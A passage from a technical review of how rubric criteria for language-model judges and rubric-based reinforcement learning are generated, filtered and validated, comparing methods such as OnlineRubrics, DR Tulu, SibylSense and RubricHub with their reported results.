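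The search processes ten preference pairs at a time and stops after two consecutive batches with a gain below 0.002. On one dataset, the gain fell below zero at the sixth batch and the search stopped after the seventh, when it had used 70 pairs and had about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences.

The formula makes some levelling off inevitable, though. With a tolerance of 0.5 and vectors of length 1, the rate cannot exceed 2. Even if all the criteria were unrelated, the 43rd would add less than 0.002. The gain can be negative only if the criteria's embeddings overlap, but they may overlap just because the criteria are all short instructions about answers.

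The method chooses criteria fairly well. The open model Qwen3-32B, judging with the selected criteria, was 82.3% accurate on RewardBench2, which tests whether a judge recognises the better answer. It scored 79.1% with randomly selected criteria and 75.6% with no rubric, so selection accounts for nearly half of the improvement over using no rubric. An older method that extracts principles from preferences reached 82.6% on RewardBench2, but it averaged 83.5% across four benchmarks, compared with 86.3% for this method.

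The method finally organises the core set into five dimensions: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, thoroughness, and fidelity to narrative and context. Xie and colleagues chose the number five beforehand, so it isn't evidence of how many dimensions people care about. The results of removing each dimension in turn are more informative. Removing clarity lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and removing factual accuracy lowered it by 4.4. Every removal lowered accuracy by at least 3.7 points, which suggests that each dimension contributed something the other four did not. This ranking of clarity above factual accuracy probably reflects what people reward in general chat, and it would be a poor guide to weighting a medical rubric.

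### Finding criteria and choosing among them

Variety also matters in how a system searches for criteria. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied this in legal due diligence, where reviewers examine a company's documents before a deal. They took 20 tasks from Harvey LAB, a public benchmark of legal work with rubrics written by practitioners, using 16 to develop their system and four to test it. One test task is to write a memo to a procurement committee based on eight documents. Its expert rubric has 73 criteria, including one that requires the executive summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million.

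The system runs five processes on the task and its documents, without access to the expert rubric. One proposes criteria freely and runs four times. Another goes through contract provisions, a third follows companies, people and other entities from document to document, and a fourth checks whether the analysis reflects the facts stated in the documents. The last process rewrites candidate criteria to restore missing amounts, dates and references. After the system removed duplicates, each test task had 336 to 478 candidates.

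On average, these pools contained a match for 87.6% of the expert criteria, a recall of 0.876. With the three types of task weighted equally, the pools' recall was 0.872, compared with 0.782 for a single request to the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference came from the one governance task, where recall was 0.864 for the pools and 0.661 for the single request. On the vendor task, the pools' recall was only 0.014 higher.

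Searching by contract provision added 10 points of recall, following entities added 9, and starting from stated facts added 6. Generating more criteria along existing lines added at most 1.5 points and lowered the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of candidates that match an expert criterion. A model that repeats the same search apparently returns mostly paraphrases and irrelevant items.

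A rubric with 400 criteria is too long to use, so the system ranks them. It scores each candidate criterion by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, which favours requirements that come up repeatedly. Karkehabadi and colleagues compared this ranking with one made using the expert rubric, by repeatedly choosing the candidate that covered the most remaining expert criteria.

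| Criteria kept | Recall without the expert rubric | Recall with the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

With 60 criteria, the difference is 52.7 percentage points. The pool already contained the candidate criteria that would have closed this gap, which suggests that choosing criteria was a bigger problem than finding them.

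The gap is as large as it is partly because the ranking is weak. A candidate with many close neighbours scores high, and so do the neighbours, so the top of the list can fill up with near-paraphrases. The coding rate tends to favour candidates that differ from one another. Karkehabadi and colleagues recommend that future work judge candidates jointly, but their experiments didn't include the coding rate or a similar objective, so it is unclear how much of the gap a better method would close. No method could be expected to close all of it without the expert rubric.

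The matching may also be unreliable. Ten candidates chosen with access to the expert rubric covered 44.5% of its criteria. The expert rubrics contain 58 to 73 criteria, so each candidate matched about three on average. Either the candidates combined several requirements or the matching was too lenient. GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the candidates and judged the matches, and no human checked its judgments. Always picking the candidate with the most matches would also tend to favor candidates with false matches.

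Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge that four test tasks from one field are too few to establish the exact figures. Their measure also gives no credit for a valid requirement that the expert overlooked, so a system that discovered a new dimension would gain nothing in recall and lose precision.

### When a longer rubric is worse

Adding criteria often helps. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, training on only the essential criteria of medical rubrics produced a worse policy than training on the full rubrics. But *Feedback-to-Rubrics* reports that, in tests across six professional domains, refining rubrics mainly increased the share of reference criteria they covered, while in some domains it also introduced more excessive or inappropriate criteria. Overall agreement with the reference rubrics improved in four of the six domains. Longer rubrics also usually need more requests to the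 judge.

Unnecessary criteria can reverse a ranking. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight. A wrong answer in the right style scores 2/3, which beats the 1/3 for a correct answer in the wrong style.

Language models are bad at noticing such problems by reading a rubric. Yang and colleagues took 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks, added one plausible but harmful criterion to each, and asked two models which version was better. On HealthBench, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 15% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 40%, while guessing would have scored 50%. The models may have preferred the longer rubric, although the added criteria were also designed to deceive. When the models instead compared answers written to satisfy the two versions,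 their scores rose to 76% and 91%.

The full method builds a rubric for one prompt, starting from nothing. In each round a model proposes either a new criterion or a way to split an old one into finer criteria. A new criterion has to pass two tests:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the current rubric and the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails the new criterion only.
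2. A model writes the best answer it can that meets the current rubric but fails the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it passes.

A judge compares the two answers in each pair with only the prompt for context. The system accepts the criterion if the judge both times prefers the answer that meets it. If the proposal splits an existing criterion, the system removes the old one and tests each replacement separately. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if a non-empty rubric stays the same for five rounds in a row.

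The second test catches unnecessary criteria. Suppose the prompt asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. In the first test, editing the answer to break the criterion removes all the reasoning and leaves only the letter of the correct option, so the judge prefers the longer version. In the second test, the model writes that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Spreading this over two steps doesn't improve it, so the judge calls a tie and the system rejects the criterion.

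These tests should also screen out paraphrases. No answer can meet the criterion on the fear of needles and fail a true paraphrase of it, so the system can't construct the required pairs unless the judge is inconsistent. A stricter version of an existing criterion can pass the tests if meeting it improves the answer. The procedure can't distinguish such a criterion from a new dimension because it treats both as additions.

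Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that comparing answers can stand in for training a policy on each rubric. Let $\pi$ be the policy before training, and let $S_r$ be the set of answers that satisfy every criterion in rubric $r$. They assume that training produces the policy closest to $\pi$ among those that always satisfy the rubric, where closeness means a low KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For any policy $q$ that always satisfies the rubric,

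$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid S_r)\big) - \log \pi(S_r)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The term before it reaches its minimum of zero only when $q$ equals $\pi(\cdot \mid S_r)$, the original policy restricted to answers that satisfy the rubric. The average quality of those answers therefore equals the quality of the trained policy, and one can estimate it without any training. A corollary gives the change in average quality from adding a criterion $c$:

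$$(1 - p_c)\,\Delta_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers satisfying the current rubric that also meet $c$, and $\Delta_c$ is the difference in average quality between those that meet it and those that don't. If 90% meet it and are 10 points better on average than the rest, the gain is 1 point. As $p_c$ approaches 1, the criterion saturates and the gain disappears.

The assumption is strong because real training rarely satisfies every criterion and can push a policy toward answers that fool the judge. A second theorem allows for incomplete satisfaction, but it still assumes that the policy otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. The implementation also uses a few edited answers in place of the theorem's averages over the policy's own answers. The argument makes the approach plausible but doesn't guarantee that any particular decision is correct.

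Across nine test sets, the method's rubrics identified the preferred answer with an average accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in a single request and 76.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy fell to 77.3% without the first test, to 76.1% without the second, and to 74.3% when the system compared the texts of rubrics instead of answers. Both single-test versions did better than the full method on one of the two coding sets and slightly worse on the other. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code.

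The training gains were less consistent. Using these rubrics as rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 29.1% to 38.5%, compared with 35.7% for the next-best method. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the lead over the next-best method was only 0.1 points. On the hard subset of HealthBench, the leads for three policies ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

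Yang and colleagues also ran the search for up to 15 rounds. Accuracy largely levelled off in the later rounds, but the average number of criteria kept rising, so even a system built to reject unnecessary criteria accepted some that made little difference.

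## Finding criteria by comparing answers

A model given only a prompt has to predict how answers might differ. Asked for criteria on the insulin question, it will probably list what any good answer contains, such as the reason for the treatment and advice on monitoring. A trained policy may already meet all of these, and its mistakes are hard to predict. Comparing two actual answers makes the task easier. If one explains what to do about low blood sugar and the other doesn't, a criterion on that point will separate at least those two, provided the judge grades it correctly. Such differences matter because a missing criterion affects the next update only if current answers differ on it, as follows from the variance term behind Proposition 1.

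Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) show in *DR Tulu* that answers can differ in unexpected ways. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. Some rollouts contained Python code, which hardly anyone writing criteria from the prompt would think to forbid. In one published example, the code loads survey responses from a file and searches for similar ones. The starting rubric's only criterion asked for the first paper on the technique. In a run that also compared rollouts, the system generated criteria against irrelevant code, and answers containing such code became rarer than in a run with the starting criterion alone. Because the starting rubric was so thin, the experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

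Telling similar answers apart requires more detailed criteria. *EvoLM* (2026) describes a way to control how similar the answers are by pairing one from a later stage of training with one from an earlier stage. Almost any sensible criterion identifies the later answer when the stages are far apart, but only a detailed one does when they are close.

But two answers also differ in many ways that don't matter, and the comparison alone doesn't show which side of a difference is better. Developers therefore also base the criteria on another source, such as a rubric written by people, retrieved documents, an expert's answer or the agreement of several models.

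### Pairs from two versions of the policy

OnlineRubrics, which Scale AI published in October 2025, starts from human-written rubrics and adds criteria to them during training. For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

1. The current policy and a control policy each write eight answers, which form eight pairs. The control is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
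2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads each pair along with the prompt and the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into criteria with positive weights. Its instructions require every new criterion to be based on one of the two answers, and tell it to look out for answers that exploit loopholes in the rubric.
3. Another request to a model merges duplicates and combines their weights, which leaves about eight new criteria.
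4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the rollouts on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

In the second step, o3-mini could compare the two answers to the limewater question and derive one criterion that penalizes the unneeded detail about solubility and another that rewards calling the test specific to carbon dioxide. It wouldn't have to foresee either remark, because both are in the answers. However, the remark about specificity is false, and comparing the answers can't show that. The instructions require the model to base its criteria on the answers, but not to check whether the answers are true.

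Descriptions of the method differ on how long new criteria last. The published pseudocode starts each step with an empty list of new criteria, so each criterion influences only one update. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes it as adding criteria to a growing pool. Results from that baseline may therefore not apply to the original method.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two datasets with human-written rubrics. One has 1,500 general prompts with about 10 criteria each, and the other has 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics with 18 criteria each. The table compares ways of extending these rubrics. The two rubric scores come from separate test prompts and use only human-written criteria.

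| Training reward | General rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
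| Plus criteria from pairs, control from before training | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, control from previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The paper reports gains of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone, based on the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate, which rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. After adjustment for length, the gain is 2.4 points with one control policy and 3.5 with the other. Training on human-written rubrics had already raised the unadjusted rate by 16.4 points while leaving the adjusted rate almost unchanged, so longer answers probably account for much of the increase in the unadjusted rate. The rubric scores are better evidence. They rose by about 2 points on both datasets, although the test contained none of the criteria that o3-mini had added. However, the judge was the same as in training.

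To test whether pairs are necessary, Rezaei and colleagues also had o3-mini write criteria after seeing only one answer. On both human-written test rubrics, the single-answer version scored within 0.6 points of the pairwise versions. The pairwise versions did clearly better on AlpacaEval before adjusting for length and somewhat better after. They also led by at least 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, but that test has only 198 questions, so the gap could be due to chance.

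The comparison between pairs and single answers also changes two things at once. Each pair included an answer from the current policy, while the single answers all came from the model before training and so gave o3-mini no examples of what the policy had since learned to do. The advantage of pairs could come from the contrast, the up-to-date answer, or both. A fairer test would have extracted criteria from single answers by the current policy.

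The choice of control policy made little difference. Two consecutive versions of a policy are nearly identical, so most differences between their answers must come from the randomness of sampling. Ordinary variation between rollouts seems to be enough to reveal gaps in a rubric, so the two answers need not come from models of different quality.

One published sample shows how much the additions can change a rubric. The prompt asks for an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal, and the human-written rubric has 20 criteria with 51 positive points. OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria worth 43 points, so the human-written criteria now hold 54% of the positive points. At least five of the additions cover topics already in the rubric: the starting material, hazards, alternative routes, costs and chemical names. Some are stricter than the originals, but they also give those topics more weight.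 For the other control policy, the sample lists criteria about protecting neurons with the gene NRF1, which plainly belong to a different question. This may be a mistake in the figure or a fault in the system.

### Groups of answers and the evidence behind them

DR Tulu, first released in November 2025, compares all the rollouts for a prompt in one request. The policy is a deep research agent, a model that searches for sources and writes a long answer with citations. A rubric generator that relies only on its training may lack the facts that a good answer should contain, so Shao and colleagues gave it access to sources as well as answers.

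Before training, the system runs a search on each question and gives the top ten results to a model, which writes the starting criteria. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training prompts come from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset and start with their existing rubrics.

During training, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, with up to ten searches or page visits per answer. GPT-4.1 then reads the answers, the material each one drew on, and the current criteria. It returns up to five new criteria, or none if the rubric already covers the differences between the answers. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet mention. Negative criteria penalise bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations match. Because GPT-4.1 sees the material for all eight answers,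 it has more information than the policy had when writing any one of them. If the policy finds an important study for only one answer, that study can become a criterion.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. GRPO updates the policy using all the criteria, including the new ones. Only then does the system decide which of the added criteria to keep, based on the standard deviation of their scores across the $G = 8$ answers:

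$$\sigma_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(s_{i,k} - \bar{s}_k\right)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the score of answer $i$ on criterion $k$, and $\bar{s}_k$ is the mean score on that criterion. The system drops every added criterion with $\sigma_k = 0$ and keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those with the highest $\sigma_k$.

The rule keeps the rubric short and removes saturated criteria, but it doesn't account for how important each criterion is. A criterion on which the answers split four to four has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single answer fails has 0.33. If one answer in eight recommended a dangerous dose, the criterion that caught it would rank below any five criteria with an even split, even if those concerned headings or tone. A judge that guessed at random would also tend to produce high standard deviations. The rule also doesn't test whether the answers that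 pass a criterion are better than those that fail it.

Searching made the criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues had a model with web access sort criteria into those that state a particular fact and those that only name a topic. Of the criteria a model wrote from memory, 22% stated a fact, compared with 56% of the search-based starting criteria and 52% of those added during training. The same model rated the factual criteria in these three groups as 94%, 97% and 100% accurate, respectively.

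The effect on training was smaller. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues started from a checkpoint that averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks and trained it for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics. The average rose to 54.8 with a general rubric, 55.6 with criteria written from memory, and 56.7 with search-based criteria. All three rubrics raised the score on a test of scientific literature questions by at least 7 points, and their results differed mostly on the other benchmarks. The HealthBench score, for example, fell from 37.5 to 34.8 with criteria written from memory but stayed about the same, at 37.9, with search-based criteria.

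In a longer experiment, leaving out the criteria added during training lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time. The finished model averaged 65.6, compared with 50.0 for the best earlier open system and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research at the time. Most of its improvement over the starting model, Qwen3-8B with search tools, came from other parts of the training. The starting model scored 31.9, and fine-tuning it on about 16,000 example research sessions, many of them written by GPT-5, raised the score to 53.9 before any training on rubrics. The remaining 11.7 points came from 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the changing criteria were one of several components.

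*EvoRubric* (2026) classes DR Tulu's criteria as externally generated because a separate model writes them, but that model doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues tried using Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, both to judge answers and to write the added criteria. With this setup, 1,000 steps of training raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 using the GPT models. This fits the idea that much of the useful information comes from the answers themselves, though the fixed starting criteria and a separate citation reward presumably contributed to both results.

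### Candidates against an expert's answer

A reference answer can show which side of a difference to favour. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, a system from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, use one to test every criterion they generate. They measure the gap between the reference and other answers:

$$\Delta(r;q) = v(q, o^*, r) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[v(q, o, r)\right]$$

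For a prompt $q$ and criterion $r$, $v$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1, $o^*$ is the reference answer, and the last term is the average score of candidate answers from a model. The best possible criterion has a gap of 1, meaning the reference meets it and no candidate does. If the judge gives graded scores instead of pass or fail, the system can also subtract a penalty for scores that change when the judge repeats the grading.

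The gap can lead to the opposite decision from DR Tulu's rule, as three cases with four candidates show.

| Does the reference meet it? | Candidates that meet it | Gap | Standard deviation among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 2 of 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The saturated criterion in the middle row has no value by either measure, but the one in the last row has the highest standard deviation and the lowest gap. It separates the candidates well but rewards something the expert left out.

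SibylSense builds a memory of tested criteria and shows the best ones to its rubric generator, Qwen3-32B, whose weights stay fixed. The experiments used eight prompts, each with a reference answer and four candidate answers from the smaller Qwen3-8B. On the first pass through the prompts, the generator compares the reference with the candidates and proposes criteria. GPT-4o grades all the answers on these criteria, and the system stores each criterion with the average gap between the reference's score and the candidates' scores. Another model sorts the criteria into categories, creating a new category when none fits.

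From the second pass on, the generator compares the candidates with help from the memory but without the reference. This prepares it for prompts that have no expert answer. The system still uses the reference to calculate the gaps. It selects criteria from the memory by taking roughly the top half of every category, so that one successful category can't displace the others.

The change matters because a direct comparison tends to produce criteria that suit only one prompt. In one example from a dataset of government report summaries, the first pass produced a criterion that penalized excessive detail on funding figures, with a gap of 0.167. The generator later broadened it to cover any specific numbers or examples that don't appear in the original report, and the gap rose to 0.5. On a new report, grading by the broader criterion put the reference ahead of the candidates 75% of the time, compared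 with 50% for a narrow criterion from the earlier memory.

It's doubtful whether this criterion describes a good summary. In its published reasoning, the generator seems to confuse keeping the rubric independent of any particular report with keeping report-specific figures out of the summaries. The reference happened to contain few numbers, so criteria against numbers scored well. The gap shows what distinguishes the expert's answer from the others, but not whether that makes it better. The memory for medical questions also contains high-scoring rules about formatting, a problem discussed later under drift.

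A fixed set of candidates limits which criteria this process can find. Once the memory contains enough criteria to tell the reference from those candidates, the generator gets no signal to find more. SibylSense therefore adds an outer loop. When the gaps stop improving, Xu and colleagues train a policy to satisfy the current rubrics and sample new candidates from it. These candidates should meet most of the known criteria, which shrinks the old gaps, so whatever still distinguishes the reference points to something the rubrics lack. The search then restarts with the harder candidates.

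Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a 69-year-old man who has had trouble speaking and weakness on his right side for five hours. Scans suggest a clot is blocking a large artery in his brain, and the task is to name the right treatment. The reference answer is mechanical thrombectomy, in which doctors remove the clot with a device passed through the blood vessels. It also explains why this is better than the clot-dissolving drug tPA, which is generally most effective within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms.

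Before the outer loop, the criteria in memory mostly rewarded generic qualities, such as giving the answer at the start and avoiding unnecessary detail. These were enough to reject the early candidate. The candidate from the newly trained policy was more convincing because it covered treatment up to 24 hours after a stroke, the scans required, reasons not to operate and additional therapies. But it didn't explain as clearly as the reference answer did why thrombectomy suited this patient better than the alternatives. The generator then produced a criterion requiring that comparison, and the system put it in a new category, "Justified treatment comparison". The reference answers scored far higher on it than the candidates did, with an average gap of 0.583.

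This counts as a new dimension by the definitions in the previous section, because no criterion in the earlier memory covers the choice between treatments. The case is less convincing as evidence that the old criteria were saturated. One of the highest-scoring criteria already in the memory penalises excessive detail on additional therapies and extended treatment criteria that the question didn't ask for. The new candidate includes both, so the old rubric should have been able to lower its score. The outer loop did lead to a useful criterion here, but perhaps because the new answer was different, not because it satisfied every criterion in the memory.

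Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on rubrics from each source. OpenAI's o4-mini compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, using the reference as the gold standard. A win rate of about 50% means no improvement.

| Source of rubrics | Medicine | Government report summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics supplied with the dataset | 49.6% | not available |
| Generator shown a few example comparisons | 51.2% | 48.9% |
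| SibylSense without the outer loop | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| SibylSense with the outer loop | 60.6% | 52.9% |

On report summaries, most of the improvement came from the memory, and the outer loop added only 0.3 points. In medicine, the outer loop added 4.6 points, nearly as much as the memory had gained over the generator with a few examples. Xu and colleagues suggest that the outer loop added little on summaries because the summaries may already have been varied enough, or because their quality may depend on less distinct features.

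The poor result for the supplied rubrics is surprising because they come from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset, which had produced clear gains on HealthBench with an older model. The test may favour SibylSense, because its criteria are chosen to distinguish reference answers from others, and the final judge also uses the reference as the standard. A trained policy could win partly by writing more like the references. HealthBench would have been a more independent test because physicians wrote its criteria.

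### Two of the best answers

Comparing a strong answer with a weak one tends to show the minimum a rubric should require. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two of the best answers available to find criteria that can still separate good models. The paper used this method to build a dataset of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat.

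The process has three stages. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, separately write criteria for a prompt. Each model is given a sample answer and follows principles such as that each criterion should test only one thing. Second, a model merges their lists into a base rubric. It combines two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, so "code compiles" and "code compiles without warnings" remain separate. If merged criteria have different weights, it keeps the higher one.

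In the third stage, which Li and colleagues call difficulty evolution, the system picks two answers that score high on the rubrics. A model looks for differences between them that the base rubric misses and writes stricter criteria, ideally ones that the better answer passes and the other fails. For example, if the base rubric requires code to be correct, a new criterion might require it to handle a particular edge case efficiently. The system keeps the base rubric and adds the new criteria to it. Unlike OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, it does this before training, so it can't add criteria for problems that the policy develops later.

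Two details limit what this stage can find. The instructions call for criteria that favour the better answer but don't identify that answer, so the model has to choose it. Because the system selects answers by their rubric scores, it may also overlook answers that are excellent in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

Li and colleagues tested the stages by training Qwen3-14B-Base on successively more complete versions of the rubrics. LLMEval-Med is another medical benchmark.

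| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple request | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With sample answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With several models' criteria merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With stricter criteria from two top answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The last stage contributed 1.2 of the 5.3 points gained on HealthBench and half of the 7.8 points gained on LLMEval-Med. Having a sample answer and clear principles raised the HealthBench score more than the contrast did. These figures may depend on the order of the stages, since Li and colleagues added each stage to the previous ones and didn't test the contrast by itself.

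They also found that adding negative criteria, which penalize mistakes, lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to judges grading such criteria less accurately. Gunjal and colleagues had found that including pitfall criteria made no difference. DR Tulu's negative criteria may be more useful because they describe faults that GPT-4.1 has just identified in the answers, but Shao and colleagues didn't test them separately from the positive ones.

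The 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench after an added fine-tuning stage. In January 2026, Li and colleagues presented this as a win over GPT-5, for which OpenAI had reported 67.2. Without the added stage, their model scored 66.2, just below GPT-5. For that stage, they sampled six answers per prompt from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and kept the one with the highest rubric score, if it was good enough. The HealthBench comparison was not good evidence of the models' overall ability, since the smaller model scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-5 scored 85.7. It is also out of date, because OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 with newer models and now adjusts HealthBench scores for length.

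### What each anchor can correct

All four methods use a language model to turn differences between answers into criteria. Each has its own way of keeping the model from adding a criterion for any difference it finds.

| Method | Answers compared | Anchor | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Pairs from the current policy and a control | Human-written criteria | o3-mini |
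| DR Tulu | Eight rollouts with their sources | Retrieved evidence | GPT-4.1 |
| SibylSense | Candidates and an expert's answer | The expert's answer | Whether the expert's answer meets the criterion |
| RubricHub | Two answers with high rubric scores | Agreement of several models | The model writing the stricter criteria |

Suppose that half of the current answers to the stroke question discuss additional therapies, and a model proposes a criterion that rewards this. OnlineRubrics would keep the human-written criteria, which would limit the new criterion's share of the score but not remove it. In DR Tulu, the new criterion would rank first because it splits the answers evenly. Retrieved documents could confirm that the therapies exist and what they do, but probably not whether the answer needed to mention them. RubricHub could add the criterion if only one of its two top answers discussed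 the therapies. Its models agree on the base rubric before the stricter criteria are written, so their agreement isn't evidence that this criterion is valid.

SibylSense would give the criterion a gap of −0.5, because the reference leaves the therapies out. It is the only one of the four that tests each new criterion against its anchor. That makes it better at rejecting irrelevant criteria, but also more dependent on the expert. If one of the therapies were essential and the expert had just been brief, SibylSense would reject a good criterion, and an answer that improved on the reference would earn nothing for the improvement. This could easily happen in medicine, where *WHBench*'s experts wrote much shorter answers than models do.

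Human-written criteria guarantee that the policy still earns credit for what people asked for, however poor the added criteria are, but someone has to write them for every prompt. The 3,364 training prompts in the OnlineRubrics experiments came with more than 49,000 human-written criteria. SibylSense needed expert answers to only eight prompts per dataset, and its memory carries over what it has learned to new prompts. Rubrics on Trial, which tests criteria on pairs of edited answers, needs neither human-written criteria nor expert answers, but it starts from scratch for every prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest training a rubric generator on the finished rubrics to reduce that work.

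The published results don't show which anchor works best. RubricHub's benchmark table includes DR Tulu's finished model, which scored 50.2 on HealthBench, but the two projects used different starting models, training prompts and amounts of compute, and DR Tulu's model was built for research with search tools. A direct test would train the same starting model on the same prompts and change only the anchor.

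## Learning criteria from human preferences and earlier rubrics

Most of the methods in the previous section leave it to a model to decide which of two answers is better. A preference pair comes with that decision already made, often by a person, so the task is to work backwards from the label to the criteria that account for it. An early formal statement of this inverse problem came from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, whose title refers to constitutional AI, a method in which a model gives feedback by following a written list of principles. They look for the list $c$ that solves

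$$\max_c \; \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the choices a judge model $M$ makes when it follows $c$. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles.

High agreement with human labels doesn't show that a list of principles helped if the judge would have made the same choices without it. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label in a sample of human preferences. GPT-4o on its own matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, so the principles must have carried information about them. Principles brought no improvement on the original labels, because GPT-4o already shared most of those preferences.

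### Correct or merely longer

Agreement can't show which of two criteria people were following if both predict the same labels. Suppose that in every pair the preferred answer is correct and long, and the other is wrong and short. "Is correct" and "is longer" then both explain every label. A simple model of the choice between answers A and B makes the problem explicit:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c d_c + w_l d_l)}}$$

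The difference $d_c$ is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 if they tie. The difference $d_l$ is defined the same way for length, and $w_c$ and $w_l$ are the weights to be learned. In these data $d_c$ and $d_l$ are always equal, so only the sum of the weights affects the fit. Weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, and 6 and −2 all fit equally well, though the last pair would penalise length.

| Preferred answer | Other answer | Does "is correct" predict the label? | Does "is longer" predict it? |
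|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | Wrong, short | Yes | Yes |
| Correct, short | Wrong, long | Yes | No |
| Wrong, long | Correct, short | No | Yes |
| Correct, long | Correct, short | Tie | Yes |

Even a thousand more pairs like those in the top row would leave the odds between the two criteria at 1 to 1. Suppose people follow one criterion but depart from it 20% of the time. They are then four times as likely to prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one if they care about correctness as they are if they care about length (0.8 against 0.2). Five such preferences, with none pointing the other way, raise the odds to 1,024 to 1 in favor of correctness.

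Real preferences are less confounded than this, but length does predict them. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" answer on two large human preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. It applied to about 97% of the pairs and agreed with 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. Longer answers may also have been more complete, so this doesn't show that people wanted length itself. They warn that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well, and that none of them establishes why people chose as they did.

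Rubrics on Trial separates such criteria cleanly by comparing two versions of an answer that are meant to differ in only one respect. However, a judge model chooses the preferred version, so the comparisons can show which criteria affect the model's choices but not which ones matter to people.

### Keeping rubrics that recover the label

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, solve the inverse problem separately for each prompt and use the results to train a small rubric generator. A model reads the prompt, the answers and their ranking, then writes criteria that explain the ranking. Some are hard rules, which the prompt states outright, such as a word limit. Others are principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then compares the answers again using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric for prompt $i$ only if

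$$\mathrm{Acc}_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_i|} \sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}_i} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{\ell}_{i,(a,b)} = \ell_{i,(a,b)}\big] \ge 0.5$$

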